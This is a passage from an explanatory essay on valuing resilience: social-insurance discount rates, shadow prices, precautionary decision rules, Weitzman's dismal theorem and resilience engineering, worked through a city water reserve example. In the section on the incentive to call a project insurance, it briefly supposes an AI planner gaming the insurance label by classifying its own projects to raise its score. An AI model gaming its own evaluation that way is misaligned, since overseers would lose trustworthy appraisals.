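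The older method gave no special treatment to projects that protect people in bad times. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), the guidance in force as the review entered its final months, sets the starting rate at 3.5%. This includes 1% for "catastrophic risk", which reduces the value of preparing for a catastrophe. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% for ordinary projects but explain it as compensation for systematic risk, so it can become negative for those that protect people in bad times.

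### The reserve at the new rates

The rates in every schedule fall over time because growth might stay low for generations. Each rate applies only to the years in its band, so a planner discounts a benefit in year 50 at the first rate for 30 years and at the second for 20. The table shows what the reserve's protection is worth today. The risk-free row leaves out any premium.

| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Value of the protection |
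|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Treasury rates | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 59 million |
| New standard rates | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | 75 million |
| New risk-free rates | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.25% | 123 million |
| New social insurance rates | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | 157 million |

The reserve costs 100 million. The planner should build it if it qualifies as social insurance, but not at either the older or the new standard rates. At the social insurance rates, the reserve is worth building if the chance of failure exceeds 19%, compared with 40% at the standard rates. Both thresholds lie within the credible range of 5% to 60%, so the engineers' disagreement could change the decision in either case.

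The risk-free row suggests that the argument for the reserve does not depend on the exact size of the negative premium, since the reserve passes with any premium below about 0.4%. If failures are unrelated to the state of the economy, the correct premium is zero and the reserve passes comfortably. It fails at the standard rates because those rates are designed for an average project, whose benefits grow in good times. Freeman and Groom allow a project its own premium only if its sponsors can persuade the Treasury that the evidence supports one.

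A flat yearly premium also suits some kinds of protection better than others. Discounting a benefit at the social insurance rates instead of the standard rates raises its value by 1.5% if it comes next year, by 16% if it comes in ten years, and by 109% if it comes in year 50. That makes sense for dangers that build up over time, but a vaccine stockpile may be needed next winter, and its insurance value should not be almost zero just because the epidemic comes soon. In the two-state example, protection against crises is worth 28% more than its average benefit whether the crisis comes next year or in 50 years. Freeman and Groom accept that premiums can vary with the horizon but think a varying schedule would be impractical for officials.

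An AI planner that simulates many possible futures doesn't need this shortcut. If its reward is welfare, and its simulated futures include both the economy and the water supply, the total already includes the extra value of protection in bad times. As with any welfare reward, the designer should discount only for pure time preference, and adding a negative premium would count the insurance twice. The simulation also has to include any correlation between droughts and depressions. If they tend to occur together but the simulation draws them independently, the planner will undervalue the reserve even with a perfect welfare function.

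### Resilience as a stock with a price

Another technique treats resilience as a stock, something a society owns and can build up or run down, like roads or forests. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Reviewing resilience in economics* (2018) describes this approach alongside the insurance one. Treating resilience as a stock lets a planner see it shrinking before anything fails. For example, salty groundwater can rise for years beneath irrigated fields while harvests stay good, then ruin the crops once it reaches the roots.

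Mäler and Li (2010), in *Measuring sustainability under regime shift uncertainty*, define resilience as the largest disturbance a system can absorb without flipping into a qualitatively different state. Economists call such a flip a *regime shift*. Mäler and Li derive a *shadow price* for resilience, which is the amount that one more unit adds to welfare, whether or not anyone could buy it in a market. In its simplest form,

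price of a unit of resilience = fall in the probability of a regime shift × welfare lost if the shift happens

This price helps a planner decide how much resilience to build, as well as whether to build any. Suppose the city can build its reserve in four stages that cost 25 million each and reduce the chance of failure from 30% to 16%, then to 8%, 3% and zero. At the social insurance rates, removing one percentage point of risk is worth about 5.2 million today, so the stages are worth about 73, 42, 26 and 16 million. Together they are worth 157 million, as before, but the fourth stage costs more than it is worth, so the city should stop after three. At the standard rates, the first stage is worth 35 million and the second 20 million, so a planner who would reject the whole reserve should still build the first stage.

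A price on the stock can also correct for a short horizon. If a program plans only 40 years ahead, its designer can add a reward based on the system's condition in year 40. At the social insurance rates, the reward for a working reserve would be about 272 million, which is the expected loss of 300 million discounted over the remaining ten years. This does not count any loss twice, because the program's own calculation leaves out losses after year 40.

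Walker, Pearson and colleagues (2010), in *Incorporating resilience in the assessment of Inclusive Wealth*, tried the method on the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, a region of south-eastern Australia. *Inclusive wealth* is the total value of everything a society can use to support welfare, including natural resources, buildings and skills. Walker and colleagues argue that even without accurate data, an analyst can make a first estimate by asking whether another regime is known or suspected, how shifting into it would affect people's wellbeing and other kinds of wealth, and how likely the system is to cross the threshold. They point out that the usual measures of performance, such as agricultural production, do not reveal these risks.

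The third question is usually the hardest, because people seldom know exactly where a threshold lies. Far from the threshold, an extra unit of resilience hardly changes the probability of a shift and is worth almost nothing, but close to it the same unit may be worth a great deal. A planner who misjudges where the threshold lies can therefore undervalue resilience and keep trading it away until very little is left.

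### Evidence about how benefits move

Calculating the risk premium requires an estimate of how a project's benefits move with consumption, but the evidence for such estimates is limited. Freeman and Groom found little good British evidence for public projects. Investors use a similar measure called *beta*, which compares an asset's returns with the whole market's, but beta predicts share returns less well than it should in theory.

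In Freeman and Groom's survey, 11 of the 12 invited academic experts said the risk premium should vary between projects, but only 3 of the 12 government respondents agreed. Officials have some reason for doubt. Freeman and Groom report that Norway let projects have their own premiums from 1999 but stopped in 2014, partly because sectors applied the rule inconsistently and it was hard to see how they had applied it. But they also cite an estimate by the economist Christian Gollier that using a single rate reduces welfare as much as a permanent 15% to 45% fall in consumption.

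The risk adjustments economists recommend also differ in size from those their theory implies. Freeman and Groom describe an earlier survey, by Gollier and colleagues, of economists who favoured adjusting for risk. The median recommended discount rates were 2% for a risk-free project, 3% for railways and 2% for reducing climate change. The premium for railways was less than a quarter of that implied by the survey team's estimate of railways' systematic risk. Climate policy received no negative premium, although it is a standard example of insurance against disaster.

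The sign of the premium is obvious without detailed statistics for pandemic preparation, though it may not be for a water reserve. Engineers can estimate how often pumps break and how fast demand is growing, but predicting whether the city will run dry during a national crisis requires a joint forecast of the water system and the economy. The review's short list of examples leaves out most of these difficult cases.

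Even with perfect evidence, η has to represent several different attitudes. In Freeman and Groom's model, it measures aversion to risk, to inequality between generations and to inequality between people alive today, and it also determines how much a society saves as a precaution. Someone may care a lot about avoiding disaster without minding much that later generations will be richer. In the two-state example, raising η from 1.25 to 2 changes the premium for crisis protection from −0.5% to about −0.9%, but with growth of 1.5% it also adds 1.1 percentage points to the risk-free rate. The reserve loses value overall, even after allowing for more precautionary saving. More complicated welfare functions can separate these attitudes, but Freeman and Groom advise against using them for official appraisal because they are so hard to calibrate.

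### The incentive to call a project insurance

Sponsors have good reason to claim the label when it more than doubles their project's value. Some respondents to the review expected departments to game the categories, and Freeman and Groom want the lower rate used only in exceptional cases and with the Treasury's prior approval. Departments abroad that were entitled to a lower rate have often not used it, which suggests the danger may be smaller than it looks. But British departments might behave differently if the label decided whether a large project went ahead. An AI planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan would exploit the label if it could classify its own projects, so someone else should classify them.

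It is already unclear which projects count as social insurance. IFoA's *Shaping the future under uncertainty* (2026), a comment from a working group of the British actuaries' professional body, welcomes the idea and gives examples that include flood defences, adaptation to climate change and the resilience of critical infrastructure. That list is wider than the review's own and would probably cover the water reserve. Many flood defences protect a few towns whose losses barely affect national consumption. They may be excellent investments, but on Freeman and Groom's reasoning that does not justify a negative premium.

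A local disaster can still deserve extra weight, because those who suffer it become poorer. With an η of 1.25, a failure that costs each resident 4% of a year's consumption counts for about 3% more than its monetary cost. If it costs each resident 40%, it counts for about 36% more, which raises the reserve's value at the standard rates from 75 million to about 103 million. So a small city that can expect no outside help might be right to build the reserve even if the failure would barely affect the rest of the country. Freeman and Groom would make this kind of adjustment by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people and keeping the discount rate the same for everyone.

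### Where the discount rate stops being useful

Freeman and Groom do not recommend a discount rate for effects more than 125 years away. Small errors in the rate compound over such periods. If the true rate is 2.7% and a planner uses 3%, the planner undervalues a benefit by about 6% after 20 years and by 44% after 200. For very distant effects, and for projects that could transform the economy, they recommend *explicit welfare analysis*, in which the planner works out how each option would change people's lives and compares the total welfare directly.

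Transformational projects may change economic growth, which the Ramsey rule takes as given. The government may also be able to expand, change or abandon these projects later. A planner who ignores this flexibility may reject a small first stage that would have been worth building for what the government would learn from it.

The premium formula also assumes that a project is too small to change how rich society is, which may be false of the most important protective projects. Suppose a crisis would take away 40% of consumption and a programme could prevent all of it. With an η of 1.25, the first unit of consumption restored is worth 1.9 times as much as a unit in normal times. Each further unit is worth less, so the average across the whole rescue is only 1.36 times. A planner who valued every unit at 1.9 would overstate the programme's benefit by almost 40%. Freeman and Groom think that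 few real projects are large enough for such errors to matter. Programmes meant to prevent a national collapse are the most likely exceptions.

The IFoA supports the move to broader analysis and had suggested scenario analysis and stress tests. But it also says that practical, consistent methods for taking resilience and uncertainty into account remain difficult to develop. A discount rate gives every department the same rule, whereas two teams doing explicit welfare analysis can choose different scenarios and reach opposite conclusions about the same reserve.

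Explicit welfare analysis is still a form of the welfare sum, so someone who sees resilience as insurance can accept it. Deep uncertainty is harder to accommodate. Freeman and Groom say that discounting does not work when nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them meaningful probabilities. Their possible examples are extreme climate change, very severe pandemics and catastrophic disruption from AI. They also warn that people too often claim to be in this position when estimating the probabilities would be hard but possible. When the uncertainty really is this deep, a planner cannot use the insurance argument to decide how much to spend on resilience, because calculating the expected loss and the covariance requires probabilities that nobody has.

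## Precaution: limits and worst cases in place of weights

When probabilities are too unreliable for calculating expected values, a planner can rule out the worst outcomes instead of assigning them weights. It still trades ordinary gains against losses at some rate, but it refuses to risk a few harms, however much people today would gain from taking the risk.

Precaution makes most sense when the probabilities are unreliable and the loss is permanent. Khan and Stinchcombe (2014), in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, mention farms in dry regions that pump so much groundwater that the aquifer's internal structure collapses, after which it holds less water. In a welfare sum, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh this loss. But extra wealth makes up for the loss only if it can buy a substitute, and a city with no other source of water may find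 none. The probability can be unreliable too. Multiplying the loss from a water failure by 30%, for example, gives a figure more precise than the engineers' evidence supports. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson uses the term "tuxedo fallacy" for treating such decisions as if their odds were known, like those of bets in a casino.

Some moral arguments for precaution need only a plausible danger, not an estimate of its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes two about climate change. Simon Caney argues that human rights are too fundamental to discount, and that the people who gain from the risk are mostly not those who would suffer from it. Catriona McKinnon argues that unnecessary precautions waste money, but failing to take necessary ones could leave later generations in conditions that nobody alive today would accept.

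In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Steel argues from history that regulators have often waited too long to act, as they did with asbestos, and that the harm was serious and lasting. When Steel looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution, many involved no regulation at all, and most of the others involved mild rules that were easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. If planners tend to act too late, a rule that favours early action can improve their decisions overall, even if it sometimes looks too cautious.

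### Weak and strong principles

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm likely. The best-known weak version comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A water board that accepts this can still reject the reserve because 100 million is too much to pay, but not merely because its engineers disagree about the chance of failure.

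Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require action. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up the Wingspread statement in 1998. It says that people should take precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if the cause and effect are not fully established. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. This has the advantage of giving the proponent a reason to look for evidence, whereas a company that may carry on until someone proves harm is better off not investigating. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticises an even stronger version, which demands regulation of any possible risk, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

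Sunstein considers the weak version of the precautionary principle trivial, because no sensible person insists on complete proof. Steel replies that the principle restricts which methods a planner may use. When the threat is serious, the planner should not rely on a method that cannot produce a decision without numerical probabilities. A program that leaves out every hazard without an agreed probability violates even the weak principle, because it gives those hazards a weight of zero.

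### Four rules applied to the reserve

The principle does not say how to choose between options. Four exact rules are available:

- *Maximin* chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The name comes from maximising the minimum.
- *Minimax regret* chooses the option with the smallest worst-case regret, measured against the best option in the same circumstances.
- A *probability cap* allows only options that keep the chance of disaster at or below a chosen level, and then picks the best of them by some other rule.
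- *Conditional value at risk*, used as a rule, picks the option with the lowest average loss across a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

After the review by Freeman and Groom, the government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). On the review's standard schedule, a failure in year 50 costs about 251 million at present value, compared with 100 million for the reserve. The table shows each rule's results in millions at present value, using the best estimate of 30% for rules that require a probability.

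| Rule | Without the reserve | With the reserve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 75 | 100 | Do not build |
| Maximin | 251 | 100 | Build |
| Minimax regret | 151 | 100 | Build |
| Cap of 10% on the chance of failure | 30% | 0% | Build |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% | 251 | 100 | Build |

The city's regret is the 151 million it would lose by not having built if the supply fails, or the 100 million it would waste by building if the supply holds. Under expected value, the city would build only if the chance of failure were above 40%. Under maximin, it would build even if the chance were one in a million, and would pay up to 251 million to do so.

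Conditional value at risk is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. If the share includes all outcomes, it equals expected loss, and as the share shrinks it approaches maximin. If the planner averages over the worst 5% of outcomes, the reserve is worth building whenever the chance of failure exceeds about 2%. Every credible estimate is higher than that, so the engineers no longer need to agree on the chance of failure. If the planner averages over the worst half, the chance would have to exceed about 20%.

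The results of these rules still depend on the discount rate. With only two options and two outcomes, minimax regret favors building the reserve if a failure costs more than twice as much as the reserve. At the older Treasury rates, the present cost of a failure is about 197 million. The regret from not building is therefore 97 million, less than the 100 million regret from building, so the rule favors not building. The new rates reverse that decision. Even maximin favors not building at a constant rate above about 4.7%, because the present cost of a failure is then less than the 100 million cost of the reserve.

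The choice can also depend on how the designer describes the uncertainty. Suppose the designer considers only two possible chances of failure, 5% and 60%, and compares expected losses. The maximum regret is then 51 million for not building the reserve, if the true chance is 60%, and 87 million for building it, if the true chance is 5%. Although nothing about the city has changed, a designer using minimax regret would now reject the reserve, while one using maximin would still build it.

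Maximin and minimax regret can also disagree about a single description of a problem. In Hansson's example, a lake is dying and scientists disagree about why. Adding iron acetate might save it or make no difference, and would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Hansson scores the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to animals at −5. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because a useless treatment could bring both harms, for a total of −17. Minimax regret favors treating it, because the worst regret is 5 from treating the lake and 7 from leaving it alone. Steel concludes that the precautionary principle can't be identical to both rules, so anyone who tells a machine to be "precautionary" still has to say which one they mean.

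### When the worst case should decide

Maximin is a poor rule for everyday use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth 7 or 6, depending on events, with one worth 15 or 5. Maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on the work of John Rawls, therefore defends maximin only when four conditions hold:

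1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
2. People care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

The water reserve meets the fourth condition and arguably the first. It does worse on the other two, because poor households would notice their share of 100 million, and a city can recover from losing 1,000 million, unless that figure leaves out deaths. A cheap limit on pumping that saves an irreplaceable aquifer would suit maximin much better.

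The condition that threats be realistic is essential, because maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, however unlikely those are. Suppose the designer adds a remote chance that the reserve's dam bursts and costs the city another 200 million. The worst case then costs 300 million with the reserve and 251 million without it, so under maximin the city should no longer build it. Hopster, who defends a precautionary rule for cases where cost–benefit analysis fails, finds that scholars on all sides agree that far-fetched threats do not justify precaution. But someone still has to decide which threats are far-fetched, and that again requires a rough judgement of probability.

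Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions apply only to easy cases. If a precaution requires almost no sacrifice and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, most decision rules recommend it, so such cases give little guidance when protection requires a large sacrifice. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, using practices from navigation to argue that no single formula captures what careful people do. Gardiner's conditions are more useful as a test of when a designer may use maximin than as a general theory of precaution.

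### When the precaution is dangerous too

Sunstein's main objection is that strong precaution forbids everything. Higher water bills to pay for a reserve could lead some poor households to go without heating, and people could die. People could also die if the city has no reserve and the supply fails. A rule against any option that might kill someone therefore forbids both building the reserve and not building it.

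One reply is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and that acting and not acting are rarely equally dangerous. This helps, but Steel points out that requiring a minimum standard of evidence does not remove the contradiction, because the dangers of the precaution itself may meet that standard.

Steel's solution is to make precaution proportionate. Every version of the principle has the form "if there is evidence at least this good of a harm at least this bad, take this precaution." Proportionality requires *consistency*, which means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. It also requires *efficiency*, which means that the planner should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. To find a suitable version, Steel starts from a safety target, counts missing it as the harm, and chooses the least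 demanding standard of evidence that still meets the consistency requirement.

For the reserve, the harm might be most of the city losing safe water for several weeks, and the standard might be a credible engineering estimate that the probability is at least 5%. The supply failure meets this standard, but higher bills do not, because nobody has comparable evidence that they would cut off most of the city. This version is therefore consistent and favours protection. If a pipeline to a neighbouring city would give the same protection for 60 million, efficiency favours the pipeline. The hardship from higher bills still counts, and the city can reduce it by charging richer households more.

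The choice is harder when acting could also cause a catastrophe. Suppose the only site for the reserve is behind a dam above the city, in an earthquake zone. If the evidence for a dam burst is as good as the evidence for a supply failure, and the harm as great, this version fails the test of consistency. The planner can look for a safer precaution, such as several small tanks, or for a stricter standard of evidence that only one of the dangers meets. If neither exists, precaution cannot settle the choice, and the planner has to compare the two catastrophes by size and likelihood. Sunstein is right that a ban on all risk is useless, but his objection does not defeat precaution where only one option threatens disaster.

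### Expected losses without a limit

Even a planner with a full set of probabilities may be unable to calculate an expected loss. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) showed that, under certain assumptions, the possibility of extreme disasters makes the expected loss infinite. He called this result the dismal theorem.

An expected value is a sum over all possible outcomes, and that sum can be infinite. If η is 2, every halving of consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much. A planner valuing one guaranteed unit of future consumption has to allow for consumption having halved any number of times by then. If each further halving is a tenth as likely as the last, each one adds only 40% as much to the expected value as the one before, and the total is finite. If each further halving is half as likely as the last, each one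 adds twice as much as the one before, and the total has no limit. Economists call a distribution *fat-tailed* when the probability of extreme outcomes falls slowly.

Weitzman argues that a careful planner should expect fat tails. The planner has only limited data on how widely outcomes can vary, and must allow for the possibility that they vary more than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads raises the probability the planner assigns to extreme outcomes. More evidence thins the tail, but in Weitzman's model no finite amount thins it enough to make the expected loss finite. Choosing between Stern's discount rate and Nordhaus's then makes no difference, because the expected loss is infinite at both rates.

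A modeller can make the sum finite by assuming that consumption cannot fall below some floor, but the result then depends on the floor, and no data can show which floor is right. In the example where each halving adds twice as much as the last, lowering the floor from about a thousandth of today's consumption to about a millionth multiplies the result by a thousand.

Nordhaus (2010) replies that the theorem holds only if the uncertainty has a fat enough tail and people are so averse to risk that the value of an extra unit of consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted the second condition would pay almost everything it has to remove even the tiniest chance of total ruin, which real societies do not do. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to any particular version of them.

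Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that expected loss is always infinite, but for some risks the answer still depends mostly on assumptions about disasters that nobody has observed. Official appraisals give moderate answers partly because they rely on such assumptions. For example, the harsher disaster model that Freeman and Groom consulted assumes that consumption falls by 29%. The water reserve avoids this problem because its loss cannot exceed 1,000 million.

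### Losses that cannot be undone

Irreversible harm can justify caution even for a planner who only maximises expected value. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping an option open has a value of its own when a planner will learn more later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a city owns a valley that it could sell to developers now for 50 million. In ten years it will find out whether it needs the valley for a reservoir. There is a 30% chance that it will need the valley, which would then be worth 120 million undeveloped. Otherwise the city can sell it for only 40 million. (All these amounts are present values.) A planner who has to commit today to either housing or a reservoir compares 50 million with 30% of 120 million, which is 36 million, and sells. A planner who keeps the valley and decides in ten years can expect 0.3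 × 120 + 0.7 × 40 = 64 million, so waiting is better. If the city kept the valley but learned nothing, the best it could do would be to sell later for 40 million. The other 24 million is the *quasi-option value*, which comes from being able to act on what the city learns.

The same reasoning can favour delaying protection, because money spent on a reserve is hard to recover. Suppose that ten years of study would show for certain whether the supply will fail in year 50, and that the city could still build in time. It would then build only if the supply were going to fail, which has a 30% chance, at a cost of about 74 million in present value. Waiting is therefore worth 0.3 × (251 − 74), or about 53 million, whereas building now loses 25 million on average. This does not conflict with the Rio Declaration, because the city is waiting for a study that will report in time rather than for proof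 that may never come. If the supply could fail next year, or if pumping is already destroying the aquifer, waiting risks a loss that the city cannot reverse.

Khan and Stinchcombe instead derive precaution from extreme patience. They note that Vauban, a minister of Louis XIV, worked out that replanted French forests took almost 100 years to start producing and 200 to produce fully. He added up the benefits without discounting and concluded that only the state or the church could take on such a project. Khan and Stinchcombe model a society that expects to last far longer than the time between its decisions. Each year's welfare counts for less the more likely society is to have ended by then, as in Stern's allowance for extinction. As the expected end moves further away, the share of the total weight that falls on any fixed number of years, even the first million, shrinks towards zero.

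Now suppose a policy gives welfare of u every year until a collapse from which nobody recovers, and zero afterwards. In the limit, its value is

q × u

where q is the probability that the collapse never comes. A policy that runs the same small risk every year will cause a collapse eventually, so q is zero and the policy is worthless, however high u is. In their model of a fishery, no policy that leads to extinction in finite time can be optimal if another policy avoids extinction and still gives a positive average yield.

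Extreme patience also makes research before an irreversible step very valuable. Suppose a new technology has a 70% chance of raising welfare by 10 every year and a 30% chance of lowering it by 20. Adopting it at once brings an average gain of 1 a year. If research can first reveal whether the technology is good, the planner adopts it only when it is, and the average gain rises to 7. The delay barely reduces this average because the research takes only a finite number of years. Being able to reverse the decision also helps. If the city can undo the harm and lose only 5 a year instead of 20, adopting the technology without research gains 5.5 on average.

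But the formula does not rule out every gamble with survival. The patient planner accepts a single gamble that has a 10% chance of collapse and otherwise doubles welfare forever, because its value, 0.9 × 2u, is more than u. The planner is also indifferent between a collapse next year and one in a million years, because both happen after a finite time. Khan and Stinchcombe acknowledge that their method greatly understates the benefit of postponing the end of society, and suggest comparing total welfare instead. Their result is a good argument against running a constant risk forever, but a planner that has to protect people over the next century needs another rule.

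### Putting a limit into a machine's objective

The most direct way to give a program a limit is to remove options. The philosopher Martin Peterson has formulated a rule that strikes out any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below a fixed level, and leaves the choice among the rest to some other rule. Taken literally, this can leave a program with nothing to choose from, since almost every action has some chance of ending in disaster. A more workable version allows a small probability α:

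maximise expected reward, subject to P(failure by year 50) ≤ α

The four-stage version of the reserve shows this effect. Its successive stages cut the chance of failure from 30% to 16%, 8%, 3% and then zero, so a cap of 10% requires two stages, a cap of 5% requires three and a cap of 1% requires all four. These figures start from the best estimate of the risk, 30%. If the designer starts from the highest credible estimate, 60%, and each stage reduces the risk in the same proportion, a cap of 10% requires three stages and a cap of 5% requires four.

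Many programs solve such problems by turning the limit back into a price. They maximise

expected reward − λ × (P(failure) − α)

and raise λ until the plan obeys the cap. The number λ is the price that the program puts on a failure. Tightening the cap from 10% to 5% makes the city buy the third stage, which costs 25 million and removes five percentage points of risk. That is worth the money only if a failure costs at least 500 million today, about twice the 251 million that the standard rates imply. Tightening the cap to 1% implies a cost of at least 833 million. So a designer who sets a cap has also chosen a weight, perhaps without ever calculating it.

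Rules that focus on the worst case contain a weight too. Hall and colleagues describe an objective for sharing a burden between people. As its parameter goes from 0 to 1, the objective shifts from the average burden to the burden on the worst-off person. A designer can weight possible outcomes in the same way. For the reserve, putting 14% of the weight on the worst case and the rest on the expected loss is enough to change the decision from not building it to building it.

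A cap and a price still behave differently when circumstances change. If construction costs double, a planner with a fixed price on failure buys less protection, while a planner with a fixed cap pays more to keep the risk the same. People who believe that residents have a right to safe water may prefer the cap for this reason. But a planner gains nothing under a cap by reducing risk below the limit, so it will let risk rise to the limit whenever that saves money. Separate caps can also leave a high combined risk. If 20 cities each accept a 5% chance of failure and the failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one city's supply will fail. A cap on the probability of failure also doesn't distinguish a day-long failure from a year-long one, so a designer who cares about severity would need to limit conditional value at risk instead.

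Setting the threshold requires a judgement about acceptable risk as well as scientific evidence. In *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*, Rockström, Gupta and colleagues (2023) propose limits for keeping the planet stable, including that people should not draw out more groundwater in a year than is naturally replenished on average. They base these limits on evidence, expert judgement and widely shared norms. They judge the likelihood of passing climate tipping points, beyond which a system shifts quickly and is hard to bring back, to be moderate above 1.0°C of warming, high above 1.5°C and very high above 2.0°C. They set the safe limit at 1.5°C, but someone willing to accept only a low likelihood would set it at 1.0°C on the same evidence.

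## Resilience engineering: keeping the capacity to cope with surprise

A limit on risk protects people only from harms that someone has thought of. A city that caps the chance of a water supply failure has to estimate that chance from a list of causes. If the list omits a chemical spill upstream or an attack on the pumps' software, the estimate will be the same whether or not the city could cope with one. Resilience engineering grew out of the study of accidents. Its practitioners expect every list to miss some shocks, so they advise planners to pay for capacities that help in many kinds of trouble, such as trained repair crews, spare pumps and links to neighbouring networks.

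The safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and David Woods helped found resilience engineering. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) treats resilience as a set of things a system will be able to do when conditions change, rather than a state it reaches and then has. Woods (2019) notes in a lecture that responding to surprise depends on earlier investment, so the ability has to exist before the shock. The value of this ability resembles the option value of keeping a valley undeveloped, except that nobody can say in advance what the option is for.

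### Speed of return and size of shock

The ecologist Holling (1996) distinguishes two kinds of resilience in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience*. *Engineering resilience* is how well a system resists disturbance near its normal state and how quickly it returns there. *Ecological resilience* is the size of the disturbance a system can absorb without flipping into another state, and is the kind Mäler and Li put a price on. If the system is a ball lying in a valley, engineering resilience depends on how steep the sides are, and ecological resilience depends on how hard someone must push the ball before it rolls into the next valley.

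A system can recover quickly without being able to withstand a long disruption, or the reverse. A small water tank may refill in two days, but a three-week drought empties it. A large aquifer may take ten years to refill and still supply a city through a five-year drought.

Holling's main example is the dry grassland of east and south Africa. Wild herds used to graze it hard for short periods and then move on. Two groups of grasses shared the land, one deep-rooted and able to survive drought, the other more productive but sensitive to it. Heavy grazing set back the productive grasses often enough for the deep-rooted ones to persist. Ranchers replaced the herds with cattle at a steady, moderate density, and the productive grasses took over. Output rose for a while, but a drought that the old mixture would have survived could now turn the land into scrub, and changes in the soil made this very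 hard to reverse.

He describes similar cases in forests and fisheries. In eastern Canada, spraying against the spruce budworm kept trees alive and encouraged companies to build more pulp mills, while the forest became more uniform and vulnerable to a worse outbreak than anyone had seen. On the west coast of North America, salmon hatcheries made catches larger and steadier. Fishing increased, the less productive wild stocks died out, and the industry came to depend on a few artificial stocks.

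A program rewarded for steady yearly output would learn the ranchers' policy. Until the drought comes, its reward is the same or higher without the deep-rooted grasses, and the pasture would also do well on a test of how fast it recovers from small disturbances.

Holling goes further and concludes that reducing variability in a living system always reduces the resilience of the regulated part. As a test, Holling compared the range of body temperatures that animals can survive, which is about 40°C for cold-blooded land animals, 30°C for cold-blooded water animals, and 20°C for birds and mammals. Cold-blooded land animals experience the most variation in temperature, while birds and mammals keep theirs nearly constant. The pattern fits, but three groups of animals are weak evidence for a universal rule. Birds and mammals also flourish despite their narrow range, so losing tolerance in one variable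 does not necessarily cause the whole system to fail. The case studies support a narrower warning that steady output is poor evidence of safety.

### How a margin disappears

Margins also shrink when nobody intends to remove them. In 1997 the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described an organisation as working inside three boundaries: bankruptcy, unbearable workload, and accidents. Managers push it away from bankruptcy and staff push it away from unbearable workload, and both pressures move it towards accidents. Managers can see the savings in this year's accounts, but people usually don't know where the accident boundary is until they cross it.

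Suppose a utility has 60 days of stored water and cuts this reserve by 5% a year. Each year there is a 4% chance of a drought that uses 30 days of storage. For about 14 years the cuts do no harm, because the remaining water would still cover a drought. After 20 years only 22 days of storage remain, but there is a 78% chance that the city has never run out of water. A program that learns from the utility's own records would have data showing 20 years of savings and, most likely, no shortages.

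Organisations then use the clean record to argue against investing in the ability to handle breakdowns. A presentation by Woods on the website of the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), lists three reasons they give: breakdowns are rare, past improvements have made them rarer or milder, and when a response goes badly, it is because somebody failed to follow the rules. Woods rejects all three. In the utility's case, the first two would sound most convincing just before the failure.

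Hollnagel names four abilities that work against this drift: responding to trouble, monitoring what could soon become trouble, learning from what has happened, and anticipating what may change. To respond, a utility keeps crews and spare parts ready. It monitors its remaining storage as well as its failures, and it learns by studying the droughts it barely survived. It anticipates by watching for early signs of change, so that it can, for example, ask a neighbour for water while the neighbour still has some to sell.

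Woods's concept of resilience also differs from both of Holling's properties. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, distinguishes it from rebounding and from absorbing a wider range of shocks. *Graceful extensibility* is a system's ability to stretch its capacity when a surprise takes it past the conditions it was ready for. A brittle system works well within those conditions but fails suddenly beyond them. The danger is *saturation*, when a system has used everything it can respond with. In a lecture on AI agents, Woods (2025) uses the term "capacity for manoeuvre" for adapting before saturation.

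Queueing theory shows why the last bit of spare capacity is so valuable. Suppose a single crew needs a day for an average repair, and breakages and repair times vary at random. In the simplest model, the average time from breakage to repair is one day divided by the share of time the crew is free. A crew that is busy 80% of the time takes five days, and one that is busy 90% of the time takes ten. If a cold winter brings 15% more breakages, the first crew's average rises to 12.5 days, while the second crew has more work than it can do and its backlog grows until the winter ends. Comparing the crews' costs in a normal year would show that the second is cheaper but would not reveal this risk.

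### Designs that fit the known shocks too well

Careful optimisation can create fragility. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle demonstrated this in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* with an imaginary forest planted on a grid of 32 by 32 sites. A spark lands on one site and burns every tree connected to it. The planner knows how likely a spark is at each site and leaves some sites empty as firebreaks, to have as many living trees as possible after the fire. The best designs leave over 90% of the grid covered on average, far more than a random forest could.

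The designed forests have firebreaks where sparks are common and large unbroken patches where sparks are rare. Such a forest tolerates the sparks it was planned for and very little else. One stray tree in a firebreak lets the fire through. If sparks fall evenly across a forest designed for concentrated ones, large fires become more common than small ones.

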